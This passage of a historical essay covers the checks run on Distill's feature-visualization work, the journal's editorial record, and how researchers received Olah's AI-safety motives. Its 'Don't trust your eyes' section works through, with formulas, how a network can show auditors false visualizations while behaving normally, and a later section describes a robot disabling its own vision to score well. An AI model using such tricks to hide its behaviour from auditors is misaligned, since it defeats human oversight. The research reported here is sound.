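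The test used photographs from the two extremes of each channel's activations, which made the task as easy as possible. It also gave ordinary photographs an advantage that has little to do with understanding. If the photographs that activate a channel all show dogs on grass, a participant could match the grass and choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to dogs or to grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had wanted generated pictures to avoid this ambiguity, but the test couldn't show whether they did.

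### Covering part of a photograph

The Tübingen group designed another experiment in response to this kind of concern from reviewers and audiences. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

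If a channel responds to dogs' heads, covering the head in a photograph should change its response, and covering the grass should not. Someone who has seen only photographs of whole dogs on grass might not know which part matters, but a generated picture full of heads should make it obvious. If generated pictures help people tell causes from coincidences, people who see them should predict the effect of covering each part better than people who see only photographs.

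One experiment divided 323 crowd workers into groups that saw different kinds of explanatory images or none. Those who saw none chose correctly 60 percent of the time, and those who saw generated pictures reached 67 percent. Workers who saw photographs did about as well as the second group, as did those who saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so the workers' carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

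People could do fairly well without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63 percent, only about four points less than people scored with the generated pictures.

This result is more damaging than the first because it concerns the advantage that generated pictures were supposed to have. However, no kind of image helped by more than about seven points, so there was little room for one kind to beat another. Zimmermann and colleagues also used patches of a single size and shape, which may have covered too much or too little of the important feature. Some channels, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were much easier than others.

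### Larger networks and slightly harder questions

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which Olah and his colleagues had developed their method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, collecting over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images.

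None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some of the latest appeared harder. There were reasons to expect the larger networks to be easier. For example, if superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, a network with more neurons should need less of it. With photographs, participants answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for most networks, and they did better than with generated pictures wherever the researchers compared the two.

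With generated pictures, a network trained to resist adversarial examples did significantly better than all the others except InceptionV1, the network used in the Distill articles. InceptionV1 was therefore among the best subjects for this method, perhaps because researchers had spent years adjusting the method to suit it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel developed a procedure for choosing settings for the other networks, but they couldn't repeat all of that work.

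They then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the channel more strongly than about 99% of photographs do, and equally moderate ones from the other end. Accuracy fell almost to chance with generated pictures and also fell sharply with photographs. People had learned to recognize a channel's extreme cases but understood much less about how it usually behaves.

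### Making a network produce misleading pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a small addition to InceptionV1 lets someone change its pictures without changing what the network does.

Their method relies on the fact that a feature visualization never looks like a photograph. It starts as noise and ends as an artificial image, so a simple classifier can tell the two apart at every step. Geirhos and colleagues trained one that was right more than 99 percent of the time. Call its output *E*, with *E* = 1 for a photograph and *E* = 0 for a visualization. Let *F* be the activation of a neuron that detects feathers and *D* the activation of one that detects donuts. The deceptive neuron *A* then works roughly like this:

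*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*,

where *k* is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of feathers with *F* = 8 and *D* = 1, the first line gives max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and the second gives 8, so *A* = 8. The neuron behaves exactly like the feather detector. During feature visualization *E* is 0, so *C* becomes 0 and *A* equals *D*. The program then tries to increase *A* and produces a donut. It is like a car whose software reduces emissions only when it detects an emissions test.

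Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer and gave every category the wrong picture. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make a neuron's picture show the Mona Lisa. Visualizations activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do, so in a different network they added units that stay at zero until the activation goes beyond anything a photograph causes. All 512 channels in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

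This matters if a company wants to hide something from an auditor who relies on these pictures. It doesn't show that the pictures in Distill were wrong, since nobody had tampered with InceptionV1. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) notes that an auditor could easily find the added parts by inspecting the network's architecture, but it also presents a method that retrains the existing weights instead of adding parts.

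Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined the ordinary InceptionV1. They took the picture for each output category, such as "airplane", and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs from the same category. On their scale, 1 means the picture and the photographs are as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means they are no more similar than photographs of different categories. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that these pictures don't explain how a network processes natural images.

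That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Photographs of airplanes have sky and runways in common, and a picture that isolates the airplane should leave those out, so some of the difference is intended. The check also covered only the last layer's pictures, while the circuits articles mostly studied neurons in earlier layers. Still, a good picture of an airplane should activate the middle layers' detectors for wings and other parts, and the missing scenery doesn't easily explain why the similarity in those layers is near 0.

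### What the theorem proves

The paper's mathematical result concerns what anyone can learn from a function's highest and lowest points. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and a perfect visualization method shows an image that produces 10 and one that produces 0. Someone who then predicts 5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 5.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error unless the person already knows a lot about the neuron. For any neuron, there could be another with the same two pictures but very different activations in between, such as 1 for a cat where the first gives 9. The result holds for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. Even a guess about whether an activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range is not guaranteed to be right. The pictures are fully reliable only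 in trivial cases, such as a straight-line function of a single input.

The theorem concerns only what the pictures can guarantee, and real neurons may be more predictable than the worst possible ones. The 82 percent in the first Tübingen experiment shows that people learn something from the pictures. The problem also applies to photographs, because the nine that activate a neuron most strongly aren't enough to predict its response to a tenth with certainty.

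The result explains why the checks on the curve detectors were worthwhile, especially reading the weights. The weights show how a neuron computes its output, which is the kind of additional knowledge the theorem requires, so a person who reads them doesn't have to infer everything from one picture.

### How well the articles stand up

Olah and his colleagues warned in a 2017 article, in a line Geirhos and colleagues quote, that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The same article used photographs to check its explanation of the fur neuron, and *Zoom In* treated generated pictures as one of seven kinds of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend showing photographs alongside the pictures, and using the pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a theory about it.

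This is a good defense of the work on curve detectors, but a weaker one of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, whose interfaces depended on generated pictures. *Activation Atlas* also relied on such pictures, but its baseball experiment used one to find an idea to test, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend.

Showing photographs and generated pictures together may not help much. One group in the patch experiment saw five photographs and four generated pictures, and did no better than the people who saw only one kind. The experts' scores in these tests give little reason to expect that a researcher with hours to study a neuron would learn much more from the combination than a crowd worker who answers in a few seconds.

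### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) developed VITAL, a method meant to make better pictures, and compared it with the 2017 method on ResNet-50, a larger network than InceptionV1. They used CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, to classify the pictures. CLIP classified about 7 percent of the 2017 method's pictures correctly, compared with 67 percent of VITAL's and 69 percent of real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

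*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested another method on 100 randomly chosen features. Four people and two AI models rated sets of pictures without knowing which method had produced them, and all preferred the new method's pictures. These ratings show that pictures have become easier to recognize, but not that they predict activations better than photographs do, which was the challenge Borowski and colleagues had set. VITAL also uses real photographs as its target, so a convincing detail may come from those photographs and not from the neuron.

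The two-photograph test also has a flaw, because people can apparently use the weakly activating images alone to rule out the wrong answer. If all the weakly activating images show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably not the right choice. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two networks but replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. People should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for one network and 53.6 percent for the other.

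The real baseline therefore differs between networks, and correcting for it reverses the order of these two in the 2023 comparison. This casts doubt on small differences between networks, but less on the finding that photographs did better than generated pictures. Borowski and colleagues also ran their test without any weakly activating images, and photographs still did better.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that can't be solved by elimination. Participants had to click on the part of a new photograph where a feature was active, or describe the feature in their own words. The study analyzed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score, which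 is close to what Leavitt and Morcos had warned about. However, everyone saw a generated picture, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the study couldn't measure how much the generated picture contributed.

Prediction has meanwhile become a common standard for explanations in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as

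P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

By this measure, generated pictures gave an improvement of about 7 percentage points in the patch experiment. For language models, researchers often automate the test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the method. One model writes a description of a feature, and the researchers score it by how well it predicts the feature's activations.

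Researchers still make the broader complaint that the field's evidence is weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the field's situation to the replication crisis in psychology, where many published findings turned out to be false positives, and calls for similar reforms. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the standard that Leavitt and Morcos proposed and finds that research on mechanisms inside networks meets it better than other interpretability work, but that the hypotheses in this research are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

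As of late 2026, the generated pictures are a reasonable way to get ideas about a neuron, but they are poor evidence that an idea is right. Ordinary photographs are usually at least as informative, and people understand a neuron's moderate responses poorly whichever they use.

### What the tests mean for the group's standing

Researchers rarely run experiments this large on work they consider unimportant. The patch experiment, including its pilots, took more than 81 hours of participants' time, and the 2023 study collected more than five times as many responses.

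Leading conferences accepted the Tübingen papers, and VITAL's developers still used the 2017 method as their standard baseline eight years after Distill published it.

The critics also dealt with the group as colleagues. Borowski and colleagues thank Olah for answering questions on Distill's Slack channel, the 2021 paper's acknowledgments include Schubert, for technical information given there, and Geirhos and colleagues thank both Olah and Morcos for discussions. Brendel, who worked on all four experimental papers from 2020 to 2023, had funding from Open Philanthropy, which had also contributed to the Distill prize. Because their authorship overlaps, those four papers aren't fully independent of one another, although Colin and colleagues, who found the flaw in the two-photograph test, were outside that group of authors.

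The results weakened part of what had made the articles persuasive. Many readers had presumably trusted the pictures because they seemed to show directly what a neuron detects, but a few ordinary photographs turned out to be a better guide. The first of these experiments appeared in October 2020, when Olah had already worked at Google Brain and was leading a team at OpenAI, so the people who hired him had to judge the work without such evidence.

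## The publication record: authorship, review, citations and the journal's closing

An employer who can't check a researcher's results will often look at which journals and conferences accepted them. This helps only if the people deciding are independent of the author. Olah and Carter ran Distill, and at least one of them co-wrote *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, *Activation Atlas* and the *Circuits* series. The group's reputation rests mostly on this work.

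### Anderson's count

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who founded the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, objected to this arrangement in a June 2018 post there called *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* He counted ten articles and 26 authors, 21 of them Google employees. Google also owned the journal's web domain. Olah and Carter had announced Distill as an independent organization, but Anderson found no sign that it was a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and an adviser to ask why they had created the journal, and nobody answered. He was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", although its public reviews interested him.

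Anderson also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors, but he named only three editors and counted each once per article: Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once. Distill's archive lists the same ten articles, with 28 author credits belonging to 15 people. Three of those people, or 20 percent, were editors at some point, compared with nearly half by Anderson's count. Only Olah and Carter were editors when they published, because Satyanarayan became one two months after his article appeared.

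This correction doesn't help Distill much, because the journal's independence depends on how many articles had an editor among their authors. Seven out of ten did, and by that measure the problem was worse than Anderson's figure suggested.

Anderson's figure of 21 Google authors may also include some people more than once. The archive's list of articles doesn't give employers, but if he counted credits throughout, Olah and Carter account for 11 of the 21. Google employees would still hold 10 of the other 15 credits.

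Anderson had spent his career in the kind of publishing that Distill was meant to change. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and replied that people already took Distill seriously, though his only evidence was that one of its articles had distracted him for fifteen minutes. One of Anderson's readers pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals too. Anderson answered, reasonably, that those journals had carried their companies' names.

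The journal published twice as many articles after Anderson's post as before it, so he was wrong that it was not gaining momentum. The table counts each series of linked articles once, in the year it began, and leaves out the editors' announcements. It treats Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan as editors throughout.

| Year | Articles | Articles with an editor as author |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 3 |
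| 2017 | 5 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 7 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 13 |

The three editors wrote or co-wrote seven of the first ten articles and six of the 20 published after Anderson's post. Cammarata and Greydanus helped draft the editors' closing statement in 2021, so they were presumably editors by then. Counting them raises the later figure to seven.

The number of people who had published in the journal rose from 15 to 73. *Feature-wise transformations* (Dumoulin, Perez and colleagues, 2018), the next article after Anderson's count, described ways for one source of information to control how a network processes another. One of its seven authors was Yoshua Bengio, who had once accepted Olah as a PhD student. The Google label also became less accurate over time, since both founders had moved to OpenAI by March 2020, when Olah and colleagues published *Zoom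 In*.

The improvement looks smaller if each article in a series counts separately. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists 13 items, and Olah or Carter was an author of six. Distill had become a more open journal for machine learning in general, but the founders and their colleagues still wrote most of its interpretability articles.

In 2021, Distill's editors answered criticism that the journal published their own work. They said that few people were interested in making the kind of articles Distill published, and that many of those people were already editors. Other authors, such as Satyanarayan, had joined the editorial team after publishing in the journal. The editors had also held back several of their own articles to avoid looking corrupt, even though they thought readers would have valued them. They suspected that happy readers who kept quiet outnumbered the critics.

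This account of how the overlap came about is believable, and nothing in the record suggests that the editors let bad work through. But the overlap still leaves an outsider without an independent judgment to rely on.

### How the editors reviewed and improved articles

Authors wrote their articles as web pages and stored them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Under Distill's instructions, an editor had one to four weeks to decide whether a submission looked suitable, and outside reviewers had about one to three months to comment. Reviewers considered whether the article advanced the field's discussion, whether it communicated outstandingly well, and whether its general claims matched its results, with their weaknesses acknowledged.

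The reviewers posted their comments on the article's GitHub page, which the journal made public when it published the article, so anyone could read the whole exchange and earlier drafts. Readers could also raise new problems after publication, and the journal might print a serious one in the article's margin if the author didn't deal with it. Most conferences in 2016 offered no comparable way to do this.

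Distill's public reviews mostly cover successful submissions, because rejected authors could keep their reviews private. Reviewers presumably knew whose work they were reading, since the drafts were in the authors' own GitHub accounts, whereas reviewers at NIPS didn't know the authors' names. Anonymity helps a newcomer, but someone like Olah, whom most reviewers would have heard of, would be more comfortable being reviewed under his own name.

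Editors could not take part in reviewing their own papers. At first they found a substitute through the journal's steering committee, and they thanked one member, Ian Goodfellow, for his help. ML Anthology's *Olah, Christopher* lists Goodfellow as a co-author with Olah of a 2018 conference paper. Such ties are normal in a small field, and Distill's editors acknowledged in August 2018 that the community's social connections repeatedly created conflicts of interest. They then adopted a formal rule that a researcher at arm's length from the authors would serve as acting editor and that the journal would name that person publicly. *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* appeared before this rule.

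Few researchers had the design skills the journal wanted, so its editors, who were unpaid and had other jobs, worked with them to redraw diagrams and revise the writing. In 2018 the editors estimated that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and in 2021 they recalled spending more than 50 hours on some of the early ones. If all 12 papers published by August 2018 had needed that much help, the total would be 240 to 960 hours, or six to 24 working weeks.

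Helping authors this much created a conflict, because an editor who had spent weeks improving an article then had to decide whether to reject it. Some authors offered to make the editor a co-author. That would have fairly credited the work, but it would also have disqualified the editor from deciding and added to the complaints about editors publishing their own work. The advice also often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's basic structure. The editors dropped the promise of mentoring in 2018, but they continued to put significant work into each article.

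This help may have been worth more to a newcomer than the journal's reputation. Olah had learned research from Nielsen in much the same way. But the editors could only help a few people like this, and they had to choose them from those who submitted.

### The prize

Under its terms, the Distill prize was legally separate from the journal and gave no preference to the journal's articles. Anderson mistakenly thought it was for the best papers in the journal. The fund was enough for 12 prizes of $10,000. People couldn't nominate themselves, so even an excellent unknown writer needed someone else to notice their work.

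The organizers planned to choose the first winners by the end of February 2018. By August they still hadn't, partly because several submissions were lecture series lasting many hours, which they had no good way to judge. They also blamed their own perfectionism, and set Thanksgiving as the new target. Distill's front page still advertised $10,000 prizes after the journal closed.

### Reviewing a disputed paper in public

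The journal's most successful experiment in judging research concerned a paper it hadn't published. In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network, often work because they contain real patterns that people can't see. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until a network called it a cat, and then labeled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on such pictures did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations apparently contained patterns that do go with cats.

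Many researchers doubted this or weren't sure what it meant. Olah and Ludwig Schubert invited some of them to write short responses, and published six of these with replies in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two respondents, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the main experiment and got the same result.

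Goh still found a partial flaw. In one version of the experiment, the MIT group gave each photograph a new label at random and altered the photograph to match. Goh suspected that the alterations were adding faint traces of ordinary, visible features, such as a cat's ear, and that the new network was learning from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the new network's 88 percent accuracy.

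The other version of the experiment answers this objection. The MIT group changed every dog image toward the same new category, such as "cat", and did the same for the other animals, so the visible features of dogs always appeared with the label "cat". A network that learned from those features would label ordinary dogs as cats and score badly, but the new network scored well. Goh found no sign of his effect in this version. The MIT group said in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), that they had designed it partly to rule out that effect.

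In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contained no useful patterns, and a network trained on them learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs. The MIT group thanked him for exposing a natural misunderstanding. They had meant that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, not that all do, and they promised to say so in their paper.

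This is much more than a reviewer usually does. Some respondents spent weeks on their experiments, and all of it took place within three months of the original paper. They had reason to work so hard because each response was a publication under its author's name.

The discussion is also good evidence that Distill had its own standing by 2019. Six MIT researchers agreed to defend their work there against critics from Google, OpenAI, Harvard, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI. One respondent, Reiichiro Nakano, listed no institution. He had already written about the paper on his blog, and Distill turned that into a citable article. The MIT group wrote a detailed reply and ran new experiments to follow up on his. This is very close to what the founders had hoped the journal would do for people outside the usual institutions.

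### Threads

In 2020 the editors tried publishing groups of short linked articles, called threads. The *Circuits* thread began because a careful study of one small family of neurons was too narrow for a normal machine learning paper. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Distill's introduction to the thread suggested that a group of people might work through them all. Anyone could join the discussion in an online chat channel, ask for a small project or propose an article.

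The thread's existing authors decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This let them publish early results quickly but also gave Olah's group more control than authors have at an ordinary journal. The thread eventually contained nine articles.

Outside experts wrote comments to balance this. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes one by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, on an article about how neurons become grouped into separate branches of a network. They saw a "striking parallel" with separate pathways in the brain's cortex. Such comments show that scientists in another field found the work worth their time. They are weaker evidence that the results were correct, because a neuroscientist can confirm that a pattern resembles the brain without checking the weights of InceptionV1. The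 process did not catch the misreading of the car circuit, which Cammarata withdrew six years later.

### Citations and the blog post without a journal

By August 2018, Distill's papers averaged 23 citations each, according to Google Scholar. Distill's editors calculated that this would put the journal in the top 2 percent of those in Journal Citation Reports, a commercial ranking. They admitted the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal with 12 papers can more easily publish only influential ones. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints and theses, many of which the commercial ranking ignores.

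The 12 papers had about 276 citations in total, an average of about 23 each, but they may have been spread unevenly. If one article had received 200 of them, the other 11 would have averaged fewer than seven. The journal had received 2.9 million views since its launch, or roughly 10,000 for every citation, so most of its readers were probably students, engineers and curious people who don't write research papers.

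A good explanation evidently did not need a journal to enter the research literature. Olah's own blog, unlike Distill, had no editors or reviewers. Its most famous article, Olah (2015), *Understanding LSTM Networks*, explains a kind of recurrent network that can keep information over many steps. ML Anthology catalogs the article with an abstract and a ready-made citation, as it would a conference paper, and gives its venue as "Blog post". Olah's author page there lists it as a notable work, beside three papers from ICML and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences.

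Those three conference papers are from 2017 and 2018, and Augustus Odena is first author on each. Olah therefore had some conventional publications by the time he moved to OpenAI, and people who disliked Distill's format could have judged him partly on those. The index lists his Distill articles separately, under "Chris" instead of "Christopher", so anyone who looks up only one name sees only part of his record.

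Even a large difference in citations between the blog post and the Distill articles wouldn't measure the journal's effect. LSTM networks were a standard tool by 2015, and anyone who used one had a reason to cite a clear explanation. *Feature Visualization* was mainly useful to people studying the inside of networks, a much smaller group. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* is a fairer comparison, since it also explains recurrent networks and Olah wrote it within about a year of the blog post. But it had a co-author, interactive diagrams and newer subject matter, any of which could have affected its citations.

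The best test of whether journal publication increased citations would be to publish the same article both in Distill and outside a journal, but Distill's rule against duplicate publication prevented this. The citation record can therefore show that researchers used both journal and non-journal work, but not how many citations Distill articles received because they appeared in a journal.

The journal may have helped Olah's collaborators more than Olah himself. The day Distill launched, he wrote that a personal blog always gives most of the credit to its owner, and that a company's blog excludes outside collaborators and often plays down individual contributors. If *Feature Visualization* had appeared on his own site, many readers would have remembered it as another Olah post, though Mordvintsev and Schubert were also authors. Distill listed all the authors at the top and printed what each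 had done. Citation totals don't show this benefit, because a citation counts the same for every author.

### What the editors concluded in 2021

In their closing statement of July 2021, Distill's editors wrote that flexible institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored unusual formats even when a journal had published them. Distill could therefore have made a difference only at institutions in between, where a hiring committee would accept an interactive article in a journal but not the same article on a website. The editors evidently thought there were few of these.

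Olah's career fits this view, since Google and OpenAI were flexible about his lack of a degree and so were unlikely to be strict about formats. It's harder to say whether the editors were right about universities. They cited no survey of hiring committees and no record of what had happened to their authors. The founders had built their own careers in company laboratories, so they lacked the experience of a graduate student applying for a professorship with a Distill article.

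The editors were also judging their own project, and people usually exaggerate the success of something they have built, so their admission that the central idea had failed is more believable than praise would have been. But they were also openly exhausted, and it is easier to give up a tiring job after deciding that it doesn't achieve much. They still thought the journal had produced a great deal of value for reasons other than its status as a journal, including the mentoring, the editors' own articles and a neutral place for people from different institutions to publish together.

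They concluded that the main obstacle to more articles like theirs was effort, not credit. Each article took a great deal of time and needed someone who understood both the science and the design. The 59 prize submissions partly support this, because they suggest that many people were explaining machine learning in other forms, including lectures, while few were producing finished Distill articles. But the journal also kept the number down by rejecting good articles to maintain its standards.

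Effort and credit are also harder to separate than the editors suggested. Suppose a researcher has 150 hours to spare and can write either an interactive explanation or another conference paper. The explanation takes the same time whether or not it earns credit, but the researcher is more likely to write it if a hiring committee will count it. If the journal had changed what committees counted, more people might have thought the effort worthwhile, so the lack of credit may partly explain why it failed to attract them.

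The strain on the editors is better documented. Several burned out, and reviews became as slow as those at the ordinary journals the editors had wanted to improve on. They worried that Distill was discouraging others from starting something better, and that people who praised it as a model didn't realize how much unpaid work it took. They considered handing it over but wanted to preserve its peculiar character. Distill could still publish papers already under review, and two articles about graph neural networks came out after the announcement, in the last issue, dated September 2021.

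### The forecast of self-publication

The editors expected most researchers to publish their own work in future, as many physicists already did by posting papers to a shared online archive. They thought informal review by colleagues was often faster and more useful than a journal's, because authors who want to publish are motivated to collect comments quickly, and colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a stranger's paper. The editors wanted formal review to concentrate on important or controversial papers, as the 2019 discussion had done.

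They also thought a journal was no longer necessary for sharing credit. David Ha, who had co-written one of Distill's first articles, was already using the journal's free template to publish papers with collaborators, each on its own website. Since these sites didn't belong to any single author or company, they were about as neutral as Distill.

Researchers in Olah's own field now largely publish, read and argue about work online without waiting for a journal to approve it. At Anthropic, his group continued the *Circuits* format on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site publishes long studies, such as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* from March 2025, and collections of early results too small for a journal article. Goodfire published Cammarata's 2026 essay itself, and many of the replies were also online posts.

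Conferences have also remained important, as the Tübingen group's papers show. ICLR has opened a track for blog posts, which gives authors a reviewed place for explanations that aren't conventional papers, as Distill did. Distill's editors were right that researchers didn't need a journal like theirs, but ICLR's organizers saw a use for the kind of recognition it had tried to provide.

Self-publication works best for people whom others already want to read. A new article from Anthropic gets attention because of who wrote it, and its authors have expert colleagues who can find mistakes. Someone with no degree, employer or contacts can publish an equally attractive website for free but may get no readers or comments. Nakano had a blog before the 2019 discussion, but Distill's invitation brought his experiments to the MIT group's attention and got him a detailed public reply.

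## Surveys, interviews and texts: how researchers received the safety motive

Respect for Olah's group doesn't show that a researcher shared the safety motive, the worry about advanced AI that drove some of the group's members. A machine learning researcher could accept that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors without caring much about interpretability. Another could think interpretability worth studying, perhaps as a way to find bugs, and still regard the danger from advanced AI as science fiction.

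### What the articles said about their purpose

Readers skeptical of the safety motive had very little to object to in Distill's main interpretability articles. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with reasons that almost any engineer would accept, such as knowing how a network will behave in the real world and detecting bias, and mentions safe and aligned AI only in its closing lines. OpenAI's announcement of the activation atlases discussed finding weaknesses in systems that people use in sensitive settings. The published description of *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, refers to "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks" and doesn't mention safety.

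In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah openly said he wanted to know how neural networks work for safety reasons, but also because it seemed an "incredibly crazy thing about the world" that nobody knew. A reader who shared only his curiosity could still read the articles, use the code and join the discussions.

He also thought that caring about safety could help a researcher spot undervalued problems, the kind he looked for, even if no one else in the field shared the concern.

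### Accidents instead of superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Olah wrote with Amodei and four others, addressed the danger directly but in terms that skeptics could accept. Much of the public discussion at the time was about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent that pursues the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues agreed with critics that these scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise, and thought it could be productive without them. They wrote instead about "accidents", meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers never intended.

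"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It can't ask people about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn good judgment from occasional answers. Habits that are safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory.

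The vase shows how they turned a vague worry into a technical problem. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving a box across the room, and a shortcut through the vase is worth an extra point because it saves time. The robot will break the vase. Its designers could subtract points for the vase, but they can't list everything else in the room that it might damage. A more general idea is to penalize all change:

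score = reward − *λd*(*s*, *s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the original state of the room, *s* is its present state, *d* measures how different they are, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If *d* counts the objects that have moved and *λ* is 3, the careful route scores 10 − 3 = 7, because only the box has moved. The shortcut scores 11 − 6 = 5, so the robot now spares the vase.

But if somebody puts a cup on the table, the careful robot's score drops to 4, and it can get back to 7 by putting the cup back. So the robot has a reason to resist every change in the room, including those that people make. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The cup would be on the table in both cases, so it no longer lowers the score. But standing still isn't always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

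"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes problems that a researcher can work on without any opinion about superintelligence. It mentions the longer-term concern mainly by predicting that these problems will matter more as AI becomes more capable. The researchers who wrote it also had similar jobs to the people they wanted to persuade. Three worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

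The paper became a standard reference. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, described its list of problems as commonly cited and compared three of them with failures of real systems. They found its vocabulary useful but too narrow, because it sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong and left out the people and institutions around a system. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites both papers and argues that presenting AI safety as mainly a matter of human survival can put off researchers who come to the subject for other reasons. Amodei and colleagues had held a similar view nine years earlier.

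These citations show that the framing got researchers to discuss the problems, but not that those researchers came to share the underlying worry. Someone might cite the paper because a medical classifier fails at a new hospital, which is an accident by the paper's definition but has nothing to do with superintelligence.

### A direct argument in Distill

Distill published one article that openly argued for safety. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, begins by stating that the goal of long-term AI safety is to make sure that advanced AI systems reliably do what people want.

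Irving and Askell argued that part of this problem concerns people. In one proposed method, two AI systems debate a question and a person decides which to believe. The method fails if people are easily misled, and improving the AI wouldn't show whether they are. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people would play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers could learn how well people judge such debates before any AI could argue as well as the human debaters.

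They addressed readers who already took safety seriously or were willing to. The journal's format gave their argument a permanent place in the literature, but it included no circuits or pictures that a skeptic could admire apart from the argument.

At first, most of the response came from people who were already interested. A link post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, repeated the complaint that safety experiments were often limited to video games, robotics and other simple tasks, although the human difficulties might appear only when people discuss questions about values. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and Askell said they met regularly with social scientists to discuss AI alignment, and invited others to apply for full-time jobs. The title led some readers to expect many more jobs than existed.

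Comparing these responses with the citations to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be an unfair way to measure the two approaches. That paper came out earlier and offered machine learning researchers problems they already knew how to work on, while Irving and Askell were asking for help from another profession.

### Olah's reasons

The most detailed early account of why Olah thought interpretability would make AI safer is by Evan Hubinger, who published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019. Hubinger wrote it after a lot of discussion with Olah, but stressed that it was his own interpretation.

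Hubinger gave four reasons. Researchers could examine a system for problems before anyone relied on it. They could give a system feedback on how it had reached an answer, as well as on the answer itself. If they understood networks better, they might design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. Finally, they might use a network as a "microscope", finding out what it had learned about the world without letting it act on its own.

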